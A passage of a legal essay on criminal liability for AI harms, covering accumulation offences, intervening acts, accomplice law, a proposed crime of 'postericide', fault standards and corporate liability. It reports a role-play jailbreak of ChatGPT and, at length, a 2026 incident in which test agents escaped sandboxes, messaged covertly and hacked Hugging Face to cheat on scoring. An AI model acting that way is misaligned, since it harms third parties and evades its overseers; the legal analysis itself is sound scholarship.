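In *La expansión del derecho penal* (1999), the Spanish criminal lawyer Jesús-María Silva Sánchez proposed reserving prison for offences that meet the traditional requirements for blaming an individual, including a close link to harm or real danger. He would let the state relax those requirements for risk offences if it punished them only with fines or the loss of rights, such as the right to practise a profession. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would fail his test, because it allows up to 20 years in prison without any proof that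 the model could hurt someone. The bill's ten-year industry ban for ordinary employees would come much closer to passing.

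## Harms with many contributors and harms done through other people

Silva Sánchez wanted courts to imprison people only for conduct closely linked to harm or real danger. With AI, that link can be weak. A catastrophe might result from the combined work of many laboratories, none of which could have caused it alone, or a terrorist might cause one with a model that its developer released for ordinary use. Both would be remote harms, which follow from the forbidden conduct only through later events or other people's choices.

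### Danger that builds up

Feinberg used the term accumulative harm for damage that many people cause together although each contribution would be harmless alone. Suppose twenty factories discharge waste into a river that can absorb the waste of ten. Together they kill all the fish, though the waste from any one factory would kill none. A ban on all discharge would close twenty useful factories, so Feinberg thought an authority should decide how much waste the river can take and divide that amount among the factories through permits. A factory then does wrong if it discharges more than its permit allows.

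Without such a scheme, a prosecutor would have to prove that a particular factory killed the fish. Criminal courts normally apply the but-for test, under which conduct causes a result only if the result would not have happened without it. Without any one factory, the other nineteen would still have killed the fish, so every owner would be acquitted.

The US Supreme Court applied the test strictly in *Burrage v. United States* (2014). Burrage had sold heroin to a man who died after taking it with several other drugs. Experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but could not say that the man would have lived without it. The Court reversed Burrage's conviction for causing the death, which carried a minimum sentence of 20 years. It pointed out that Congress could have written the law to cover drugs that merely contribute to a death.

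The test, read literally, also fails when a rival would have done the same thing. Courts usually avoid this by defining the result narrowly. A hired killer cannot escape conviction by showing that a second killer was waiting, because he still caused this death at this moment. Similarly, if the invented laboratory's model escaped in March and killed people, the directors could not rely on the fact that a competitor's model would have escaped in June. They would have a better defence if their laboratory was one of five that had published overlapping methods, which a sixth group then combined into a lethal system, because the group might have built the same system without their laboratory's papers.

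A legislature can avoid this problem by making the contribution itself an offence, as the Supreme Court suggested in *Burrage*. Under the US Clean Water Act, a person who knowingly discharges a pollutant without a permit faces up to three years in prison, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the discharge harmed the waterway. The maximum rises to 15 years if the offender knows that the discharge puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. An AI law could likewise punish each laboratory that trains a large model without a licence, regardless of what other laboratories do.

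German lawyers call such crimes *Kumulationsdelikte*, or accumulation offences, a term the criminal lawyer Lothar Kuhlen proposed in 1986 for water pollution. Silva Sánchez objected that asking "what if everyone did this?" is a sensible basis for administrative rules but a poor reason to call one person a criminal. The penal theorist Andrew von Hirsch was more willing to accept these offences, because people who share a river can owe each other some co-operation, provided that the burden isn't too great. For a company that spends billions on computing, applying for a licence is a modest burden, but a permanent ban on its main line of work would be a heavy one.

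The offence would also need a lower limit on what counts as a criminal contribution. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design that nearly all leading language models use. They contributed more to today's models than most laboratories have, but nobody could reasonably call them criminals for it.

### Five laboratories

Suppose five laboratories together create a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people alive. If one of them withdrew, the chance would fall to 4.8 per cent. That laboratory's marginal risk, the difference its participation makes, is therefore 0.2 percentage points, or 16 million expected deaths (0.002 × 8 billion).

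An equal share of the total risk of 5 percentage points would be 1 percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths, which is five times each laboratory's marginal risk. If every laboratory counts only its own marginal risk, the five figures add up to 1 percentage point, and nobody is held responsible for the other 4.

If the five laboratories' risks were independent, each laboratory would have about a 1.02 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe, and one withdrawal would reduce the total risk to about 4 per cent. In the example, the total falls only to 4.8 per cent because the departing laboratory's competitors hire its engineers and take over its customers, which replaces about four-fifths of the risk it removed by leaving.

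Later withdrawals might make more difference, because fewer rivals remain to take over the work. With invented figures for the later steps, the result could look like this:

| Laboratories still working | Chance of catastrophe | Reduction from the latest withdrawal | Expected deaths avoided by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0% | – | – |
| 4 | 4.8% | 0.2 points | 16 million |
| 3 | 4.5% | 0.3 points | 24 million |
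| 2 | 4.0% | 0.5 points | 40 million |
| 1 | 3.0% | 1.0 point | 80 million |
| 0 | 0% | 3.0 points | 240 million |

Stopping all five laboratories avoids 25 times as many expected deaths as stopping one. This is a strong argument for a law that binds every laboratory, since a laboratory that voluntarily stops alone gives up its business to avoid only a small fraction of those deaths.

But marginal risk would be a bad measure of guilt. The last laboratory to stop removes 15 times as much risk as the first, although all five may have done the same work. No expert could measure the difference between a risk of 5 per cent and one of 4.8 per cent. The total risk might even rise if the most careful laboratory left and its engineers joined careless rivals. Anthropic has defended its own work on frontier models as a bet that it is better to have safety-minded developers among the leaders.

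### "Someone else would do it"

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, is offered a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, someone else will take the job and work harder at it. Anyone who looks only at consequences will probably tell George to accept. Williams objected that George is more responsible for what he does himself than for what he could have stopped someone else from doing.

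The British philosopher Jonathan Glover used a story about a hundred armed bandits and a hundred villagers to argue that people aren't excused just because each contributed very little to a harm. One week, each bandit steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every villager, so no villager could notice what any one bandit took. If taking too little to notice excused each bandit, nobody would have done anything wrong that second week, even though the villagers still go hungry.

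Criminal law normally excuses people who could not fairly have been expected to act otherwise, such as someone acting under a death threat. A laboratory that stops dangerous research may lose customers and investors, but that pressure is much weaker. So the plea that a rival would have done the same research should not affect guilt.

A chief executive who has publicly asked for limits on every laboratory, including her own, might receive a lighter sentence than one who has lobbied against any limits, because she has shown less indifference to other people's safety. Both may have continued training models, but only the first can plausibly claim that she was caught in a race she wanted to end.

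The argument that someone else would do the research anyway is strongest when a legislature is deciding whether to create an offence. If rivals would replace all the work that a ban stops, the ban punishes people without making anyone safer. A national law can deal with domestic rivals by binding them too, but it cannot deal with research that moves abroad.

### When another person chooses the harm

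In *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to Marco Bosque, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter because Bosque was an adult who had made a free and informed decision. Lawyers call such a decision a free intervening act, and it normally means that the earlier person did not legally cause the result. Someone who downloads a model and uses it to make a weapon acts just as freely, so the developer would normally not be the legal cause of any resulting deaths.

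American courts sometimes hold one person criminally responsible for harm that another chose to cause, if the first could foresee it. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted James and Jennifer Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter after their 15-year-old son shot dead four pupils at his school, and each parent received 10 to 15 years in prison. Before the convictions, an appeal court had ruled that jurors could find the killings foreseeable from what the parents knew about their son. A company that releases a model to millions of strangers has no comparable knowledge about any of them.

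A legislature can also write an offence that holds people liable even when someone else's interference led to the harm. In *Empress Car Co v National Rivers Authority* (1998), an unknown person had opened the tap of a company's diesel tank, and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution because it had kept diesel in a tank with an unlocked tap, and vandalism is an ordinary occurrence. The offence was one of strict liability, and the Lords in *Kennedy* declined to extend the reasoning to manslaughter. The reasoning would suit an offence of failing to protect model weights against thieves, provided that the penalty was a fine.

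Von Hirsch and the legal philosopher A. P. Simester argue in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011) that foreseeing another person's crime is not enough to make someone responsible for it. They also require fair imputation, a good reason why someone should answer for what another person chose to do. For instance, a city might believe that begging makes a street look neglected and so attracts thieves. Even if that were true, the beggars would not be responsible for the thefts unless they encouraged or helped the thieves, or had a special duty to stop them.

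On this account, a developer who advertises a model to fraudsters has made their crimes partly its own. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, takes a similar view of people who deliberately design and offer AI tools for crime, and suggests that courts might treat them as accomplices of the tools' users. She is much more cautious about a lawful service that causes unintended harm. In her view, punishing its provider to prevent such harm would rest on "unstable grounds for criminal law".

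### Helping a criminal and releasing weights

An accomplice can be guilty without having caused the crime, even though the person who committed it chose freely. A driver who takes a gang to rob a bank is guilty of the robbery if he meant to help. The US Supreme Court explained the limits of this liability in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had accused American gun makers of supplying dealers while knowing that some dealers sold to traffickers. The Court applied the federal law of aiding and abetting and ruled unanimously for the makers, because an accomplice must take part in a crime and want it to succeed, and knowing that some customers will break the law is not enough.

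Knowing what a particular customer plans to do can be enough to make a supplier criminally liable. In 1946 a British military court in Hamburg convicted the businessman Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill prisoners. It acquitted a technician at the firm who had no influence over the sales. American federal law also makes it a crime to teach someone how to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction, knowing that the person intends to use it for a violent federal crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison, even if no attack follows.

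None of this covers a developer that publishes model weights for everyone. Suppose 20 million people download a model, and one in a million of them wants to commit mass murder. The developer can work out that about 20 would-be murderers have the model, but it doesn't know who they are and doesn't want them to succeed. Similarly, a car maker knows that some robbers will escape in its cars.

The comparison with cars fails because a released model could do more harm and nobody can recall its weights. A legislature that wanted to punish dangerous releases should therefore create an endangerment offence instead of stretching the law of assistance. It could forbid anyone to publish a model that had failed a specified test, such as a test of whether the model gives a novice substantial help with a pathogen. The developer's wrong would be its own carelessness, like that of someone who leaves a loaded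 gun in a playground, and the prosecutor would not need to connect the release to any later crime.

A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers keeps more control over it, although users sometimes trick the chatbot. Fiorinelli and Zucca (2025), in *Regulating AI to Combat Tech-Crimes*, report that an older version of ChatGPT refused to explain how to hijack a power grid, but started to answer when they asked it to play a dead grandmother who used to describe the method at bedtime. A developer has a good excuse if nobody had seen the trick before, but a much weaker one if it had been circulating for a year. Fiorinelli and Zucca also note that neither the EU's cybercrime laws nor its AI Act directly deals with criminal misuse of generative AI.

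### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. A year later Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after prosecutors read conversations between ChatGPT and the accused, Phoenix Ikner. According to Uthmeier, Ikner asked what gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus, as Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports.

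Uthmeier is relying on the law of assistance, under which anyone in Florida who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). In the same announcement, he said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". His prosecutors ordered OpenAI to hand over its policies and training materials on users' threats and on reporting crimes, along with organisation charts and a list of everyone working on ChatGPT.

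*Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that the chatbot gave factual answers anyone could find on the internet and did not encourage anything illegal. The availability of the information is a weak defence on its own, because someone who knows what a burglar plans and reads a public map aloud to him is still helping him. Panattoni also cites a report by Europol, the EU's police agency, which accepted that such information is public but found that a chatbot makes it easier to use by answering a user's questions with specific steps.

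Lack of such knowledge is a much stronger defence. Florida's standard jury instructions require an accomplice to have had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done". A shop assistant who told a stranger which ammunition fitted his gun would not be guilty of murder unless the assistant knew of the plan and meant to help. So in making the comparison with a person, Uthmeier assumes the knowledge and intent he would have to prove. Much depends on what else Ikner wrote, and on whether anyone at OpenAI saw it before the shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argued in one woman's civil suit that it could not have known what Ikner planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

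Uthmeier has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for damages. The criminal investigation was ongoing on 1 June, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). In September, Uthmeier sought to prevent OpenAI's development through a filing in the civil case (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). That month he also called for new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU's *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). His proposal includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. This may mean he doubts whether existing law is enough.

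Florida does not appear to have charged OpenAI by early December 2026. In October, Ikner's lawyers asked the state to disclose what the criminal investigation had found, in case it bears on his guilt or sentence. His trial is due to start on 8 June 2027 (WTXL, *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*). *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI had asked a federal court to dismiss amended suits by survivors and victims' families.

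OpenAI knew more about the user in a Canadian case. In June 2025 it closed the user's account for breaking its rules on violent content, but decided the danger was not imminent and credible enough to report to the police. The user opened a second account, and on 10 February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and private claimants are suing the company and Altman. On 3 December a judge in California ordered the release of most of the conversations quoted in the suits, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

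Imputing the harm to the company is easier to defend here than in Florida, because the company had noticed this particular user. But criminal law rarely punishes people for failing to report a danger unless a statute or a special relationship requires them to. A legislature could require companies to report credible threats and make it a crime to knowingly ignore that duty. It would have to set the threshold for reporting carefully, because a company afraid of prosecution might send the police thousands of conversations from novelists and unhappy teenagers.

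A third investigation involves no human criminal between the company and the harm. Arizona's Attorney General, Kris Mayes, has opened a criminal inquiry into OpenAI and other AI companies over what she called the apparent entry of uncontrolled AI agents into banks, according to 24 Chasa's *Аризона разследва OpenAI заради опасения от атаки на техни ботове срещу банки*. The inquiry may not lead to charges. A company could hardly argue that its software broke the causal chain by making a free and informed choice, because the law treats software as a tool, but the prosecution would still have to prove fault.

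### A risk nobody agreed to

One argument holds that if a few company directors expose everyone on Earth to a dangerous AI system, they do wrong even if no harm follows, because they had no right to make that decision for eight billion other people. Air passengers accept the risk of a crash when they board. People who live near a factory have usually not agreed to its risks, but they can object to its permit, move away or sue. They could do none of these things about an AI system that threatened everyone, and people who are not yet born cannot even protest.

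The American legal scholar George Fletcher described a similar unfairness in 1972. Drivers expose each other to roughly equal risks and all benefit from the roads, so none has much reason to complain if the others drive carefully. A risk that only one side imposes needs a stronger justification. An AI laboratory may endanger a farmer in Malawi who poses no danger to it and has never used a chatbot.

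Strictly requiring consent from everyone put at risk would forbid far too much. Aircraft sometimes crash onto people who never fly, and a single objector could stop every power station. Societies deal with this by letting public authorities approve risks on everyone's behalf. That suggests treating a licence as a substitute for consent and making it an offence to go ahead without one. The argument from consent gives less support to banning work that an elected legislature would approve.

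A national licence is an imperfect substitute, because about 96 per cent of the people exposed to an American laboratory's risks live outside the United States and cannot vote for Congress. They also cannot vote on a ban that might delay a cure they need. Many people think it is worse to endanger someone than to withhold a benefit, but patients who need the cure may not be persuaded.

The consent argument is strongest on behalf of people already alive. Future people who inherit a damaged world could complain about it, but extinction would leave nobody to complain. The British philosopher Derek Parfit also pointed out that large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born. Someone who exists only because of a reckless policy can hardly claim that a careful one would have been better for them. An offence meant to protect future generations therefore needs another basis, such as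 the survival of humanity as a whole.

### Postericide

The political theorist Catriona McKinnon proposed such an offence, which she called postericide, in *Endangering Humanity: An International Crime?* (2017). A person commits it through intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about" the extinction or near-extinction of humanity, whether or not extinction follows. She developed the idea mainly with climate change in mind and wanted an international court to try the people responsible.

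The conduct element is hard to satisfy in most climate cases, because warming is an accumulative harm and no single oil company's emissions could end humanity. It might fit AI better, if one laboratory could build a system capable of killing everyone. But the phrase "fit to bring about" does not specify how probable extinction must be. Conduct with a 1 in 10 chance of ending humanity surely qualifies, and conduct with a 1 in a billion chance presumably does not. The five laboratories fall between these, and the answer for each may depend on whether the court considers its marginal risk of 0.2 per cent or the joint risk of 5 per cent.

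Recklessness about extinction is also harder to prove than recklessness about an escape. The memo to the hypothetical laboratory's directors described the risk of an escape but did not mention extinction. Prosecutors of real executives might have more evidence, because in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But using that statement against them would give other executives a good reason never to sign a similar one.

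The International Criminal Court could try the offence only if its member states amended its founding treaty, the Rome Statute. The treaty normally requires intent and knowledge, so members would also have to accept recklessness as enough for guilt of what would be among the world's gravest crimes. The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI laboratories, are not members of the court.

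McKinnon deliberately chose a name for the crime that recalls genocide. The name may be appropriate for someone who tries to wipe out humanity, but it is much harder to justify for a researcher who hoped to cure diseases and took a risk that other experts considered negligible. Judges might refuse to convict such a researcher of a crime with that name, even if the evidence met its definition.

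## Who would be guilty, and of what state of mind

To convict someone of postericide, prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness, as they would under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A legislature could set a higher or lower standard. The choice matters a great deal at AI companies, because people who work on the same model can have very different beliefs about what it might do.

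### Five levels of fault

Suppose an AI model escapes during a test and shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. To prove intention, a prosecutor would have to show that someone at the company wanted the death, or the attack if the offence covers attacks, and AI developers almost never want either.

Under the Model Penal Code, people knowingly cause a result if they are aware that it is practically certain to follow. Few single tests would meet that standard, but a long series of tests might. If a company runs 1,000 tests and each has an independent 0.5 per cent chance of an escape, the chance of at least one escape is about 99.3 per cent. Courts rarely treat such statistical foresight as knowledge. For example, the directors of a firm that builds hundreds of skyscrapers are not considered murderers, even though they can be almost sure that a worker will die.

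Recklessness means consciously taking a risk, so it depends on whether the developer was aware of the danger. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because the jury had been allowed to convict them even if neither had noticed the danger. Under the Model Penal Code, the jury must also find that a law-abiding person would have behaved very differently.

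Negligence covers people who failed to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Criminal courts usually require a gross failure, not ordinary carelessness. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist did not properly examine the back of a boy's eyes and missed signs of the condition that killed him five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her manslaughter conviction, holding that the jury should have considered only the danger that was obvious from what she knew at the time, not what a proper examination would have shown her. By the same reasoning, English prosecutors could not base a manslaughter case on what a developer would have learned from a safety test it skipped. Parliament could fill this gap by making it an offence to skip the test.

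Under strict criminal liability, it would be enough that the company's model had caused the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in of July 2026 is a good test of these rules because the agents acted without instructions. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards because it wanted to measure their full ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in "sandboxes", isolated virtual computers, and could install programs from Artifactory, a software store that OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the company's technical report describe these main events:

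- **12 May:** An agent leaves a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and start using the store as a message board.
- **Late May:** Agents use a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An internal team notices some of the messages and some forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A security tool raises an alarm. On-call staff trace the activity to agents in a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop.
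- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashes, security staff discover that agents had taken control of it. They shut it down and fix several weaknesses, and testing resumes two days later.
- **8 July:** Agents get back onto the internet and build a new message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, run their own code on 41 of its servers and download four private collections of code.
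- **19–20 July:** OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network and connects it to the break-in.

Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat. One agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" in its written reasoning and then carried on. If a person had written that in a diary, it would be strong evidence of a guilty mind, but the law does not recognise software as having one.

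OpenAI may have encouraged this behaviour without meaning to. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that some models received rewards during training after exploiting parts of their environment that they were not supposed to touch.

Knowledge of the danger was spread across the company's staff. One team saw the message board in May and the on-call staff saw it in June, but according to the technical report, the leaders handling the July crash did not know that it existed or why it mattered. A prosecutor would struggle to find one person who knew enough to be reckless about an attack on another company.

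### Why hacking laws fit badly

*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes similar incidents involving models at Anthropic, Meta and Google. A person who did the same would almost certainly face charges under the main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The Justice Department tells prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, and the company says it learned of the attack only afterwards. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not consider a charge under the current statute.

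In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the early internet and crashed thousands of computers. He had not meant to crash them, but in *United States v. Morris* (1991) an appeal court upheld his conviction under the same Act because he had meant the program to enter other people's computers. The prosecution did not have to prove that he intended the damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, meant their agents to stay inside the sandboxes. The Act also contains an offence of recklessly causing damage, but it too applies only to someone who gained access intentionally.

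Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 creates the same problem. Section 3ZA allows up to life imprisonment in the most serious cases and covers people who are reckless about causing serious damage, but only if they also do something to a computer that they know they aren't authorised to do.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident could claim not to have known that its agents could behave this way. After several incidents, he would treat another as at least "knowing". He seems to overstate what the evidence could prove. A company that knows its agents might escape doesn't know that the next test will end in a break-in. Its knowledge of the risk supports a charge of recklessness, which is not enough under a statute that requires intentional access.

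Congress could instead make it an offence to recklessly run an AI agent that breaks into someone else's computer. The trial would then be about the company's precautions, not whether anyone intended the break-in. Mills (2026) reports in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the hacking statute to "AI agent operators".

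Existing law is better suited to punishing a cover-up. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing federal regulators by hiding a theft of customer data. Prosecutors did not have to show that he took part in the theft. Someone at an AI company who lied to investigators about an escape could be charged in the same way, whoever or whatever had directed the agents. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the break-in a day after making the connection.

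### Investigations since the break-in

In August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said the company might have broken state and federal law (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer-protection laws (Reuters, *US state launches probe into OpenAI after AI agent hacks Hugging Face*, 2026), and Delaware issued an investigative subpoena (Baker, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

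California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and states that OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

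The case is civil. It accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could cost it far more.

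California's Penal Code also makes a public nuisance a misdemeanour, but Attorney General Rob Bonta did not use it. As of early December 2026, no prosecutor appears to have charged anyone over the Hugging Face break-in or announced a criminal investigation into it. The criminal inquiries in Florida and Arizona concern the university shooting and the suspected entry of AI agents into banks.

### An executive, a researcher and an engineer

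Suppose a legislature makes it a crime to recklessly let a dangerous model escape. A company's model then escapes, and prosecutors consider charging three of its employees.

The chief executive approved the training run. She has said in interviews that AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but she was talking about the whole industry. If she expected 200 large training runs and thought them equally dangerous, her estimate would imply a risk of about 1 in 2,000 for this one. A jury might still call that substantial, given how many people could die.

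She could also argue that the risk was justified because a less careful rival would otherwise have taken the lead. Believing this would not be enough to acquit her. Recklessness usually requires that the defendant was aware of the risk, but the jury decides whether taking it was reasonable. Jurors would probably care less about her interviews than about what she did, such as whether she paid for monitoring or overruled staff who wanted more time. A memo warning her about this particular model would be much stronger evidence than a general prediction.

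A senior researcher who designed a training run might sincerely believe that the risk of the model escaping was negligible. If the jury believes him, he was not reckless, however foolish his opinion. The jury might not believe him if he had read the logs of an earlier escape. Prosecutors sometimes rely on wilful blindness, which the US Supreme Court defined in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011) as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirmation. That doctrine would not apply to someone who thought an escape was very improbable.

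A negligence offence could cover the researcher only if his belief was grossly unreasonable. In English civil law since *Bolam* (1957), a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the treatment. An AI researcher could call respected experts who share his view. While the field remains so divided, negligence may be almost as hard to prove as recklessness.

Under a recklessness standard, a court can therefore convict the executive who worried about the danger and acquit the researcher who dismissed it, which is an odd result. A company could also reduce its legal exposure by letting its least worried employee approve every training run. A legislature could discourage this by requiring whoever approves a run to read the results of specified tests and sign a record of them. That person could still disagree with the results but could not claim to be unaware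 of them.

The engineer maintains the software store that the model used to escape. She thinks it is ordinary and knows nothing about the model's abilities, so she has not consciously taken any risk with it. Her legal position would be worse if she saw an alarm and misjudged it. On the published facts, a prosecutor looking for someone at OpenAI who had seen a clear warning would reach the on-call staff of 27 June before the company's leaders, who had far more power to prevent the break-in. But nothing published suggests that those staff expected an attack on another company.

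### Warnings as evidence

Politicians and state lawyers already use AI companies' own warnings against them. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Hawley called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk to support his inquiry. California's complaint points out that OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which shows that the company knew about the general danger. The alarm on 27 June is better evidence of what it knew about these agents.

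The threat of prison could discourage internal warnings as well as public statements. A company's lawyers might tell staff to stop writing memos about their concerns, and then even its directors would know less about the technology. Some of this pressure may exist without a new criminal offense. California alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

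Outside investigators have a similar concern. Wijk and colleagues write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting independent researchers after future incidents, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI had agreed to their visit and shared more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning. A company whose managers faced prison would have a strong reason to refuse such access.

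But staying silent would not always protect an executive. Engineers still need to discuss faults to fix them, and under a negligence offence, never having asked about the danger could be evidence of guilt. The legislature could also limit what evidence prosecutors may use. American federal courts already exclude evidence that a defendant repaired something after an accident when it is offered to prove fault, partly because people might otherwise put off repairs. A similar rule could exclude general public warnings about AI while allowing internal records about the model in question. Prosecutors would lose little, since general warnings contain little information about any particular model.

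### Managers and companies

Prosecutors could also charge a senior manager because of her position, or charge the company itself. The possible routes differ in what they would have to prove:

| Route | Who is convicted | What the prosecution must prove | Would it cover the Hugging Face break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary individual liability** | Anyone who took part | That person's own conduct and state of mind | Probably not under existing hacking laws |
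| **Responsible corporate officer (US)** | A senior manager | A violation that the manager had the authority to prevent or correct | Only if Congress first made poor containment an offence |
| **Corporate manslaughter (UK)** | The organisation | A death caused by a gross breach of duty, with senior management substantially to blame | No, because nobody died |
| **Failure to prevent, as Slabe proposes** | The company | Harm above a set threshold, caused by the company's AI system | Yes, if the damage was large enough |

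The American doctrine comes from food and drug law. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse on two separate visits. Park said he had given the problem to subordinates he trusted. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he had been fined $250, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had not done so. He could have avoided conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

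In 2016 a US appeal court upheld three-month prison sentences for two egg-company executives after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. They were convicted under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which can be defended in such cases because the food offence requires no fault and carries at most a year in prison for a first conviction. Applying the doctrine to an AI offence with a 20-year maximum would be much harder to defend.

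Under American law, a company is normally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and partly for the company's benefit. Courts can sometimes also treat the combined knowledge of different employees as the company's own, as an appeal court allowed a jury to do in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). This could help a prosecutor whose evidence was spread across a May sighting, a June alarm and a July crash. But the prosecutor would still have to prove a criminal act, and AI agents carried out the Hugging Face break-in.

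The American law professor Mihailis Diamantis would solve this by treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the company that controls and benefits from it. Slabe objects that a court could then convict a company no matter how good its safeguards were. The court would also have to infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harm, and investigators might find those patterns difficult and expensive to prove.

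Britain created its offence of corporate manslaughter after a series of disasters. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left a Belgian port with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The prosecution of its operator failed in 1990 because nobody senior enough to represent the company was personally guilty of manslaughter. Under a 2007 Act, prosecutors can instead rely on the way senior managers organised the company's activities. The penalty under the Act is a fine, so directors cannot be imprisoned under it.

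Slabe's proposal follows more recent British offences of failing to prevent bribery, tax evasion and fraud. Under the fraud offence, a large organisation is guilty if someone associated with it commits fraud to benefit it, unless the organisation proves on the balance of probabilities that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe would replace the dishonest associate with an AI system and describes the result as a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove that it was careful. In the United States, legislatures can generally require the accused to prove a defence under *Patterson v. New York* (1977), as long as the prosecution still has to prove every element of the crime.

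OpenAI could tell the court that it had shut down and repaired Artifactory on 5 July, before the attack. The prosecution would reply that the company resumed testing two days later, although its security leaders did not understand how the agents had been communicating. Either side could win, but the trial would at least be about the safeguards.

The defence can be hard to prove. In 2018 an English jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 employees, of failing to prevent bribery. The company had reported the payments itself and argued that a small firm did not need elaborate procedures. Other companies may conclude that it is unwise to report themselves. An AI offence on this model should therefore give companies a strong reason to report escapes promptly, such as a much lower fine.

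### Convicting without fault

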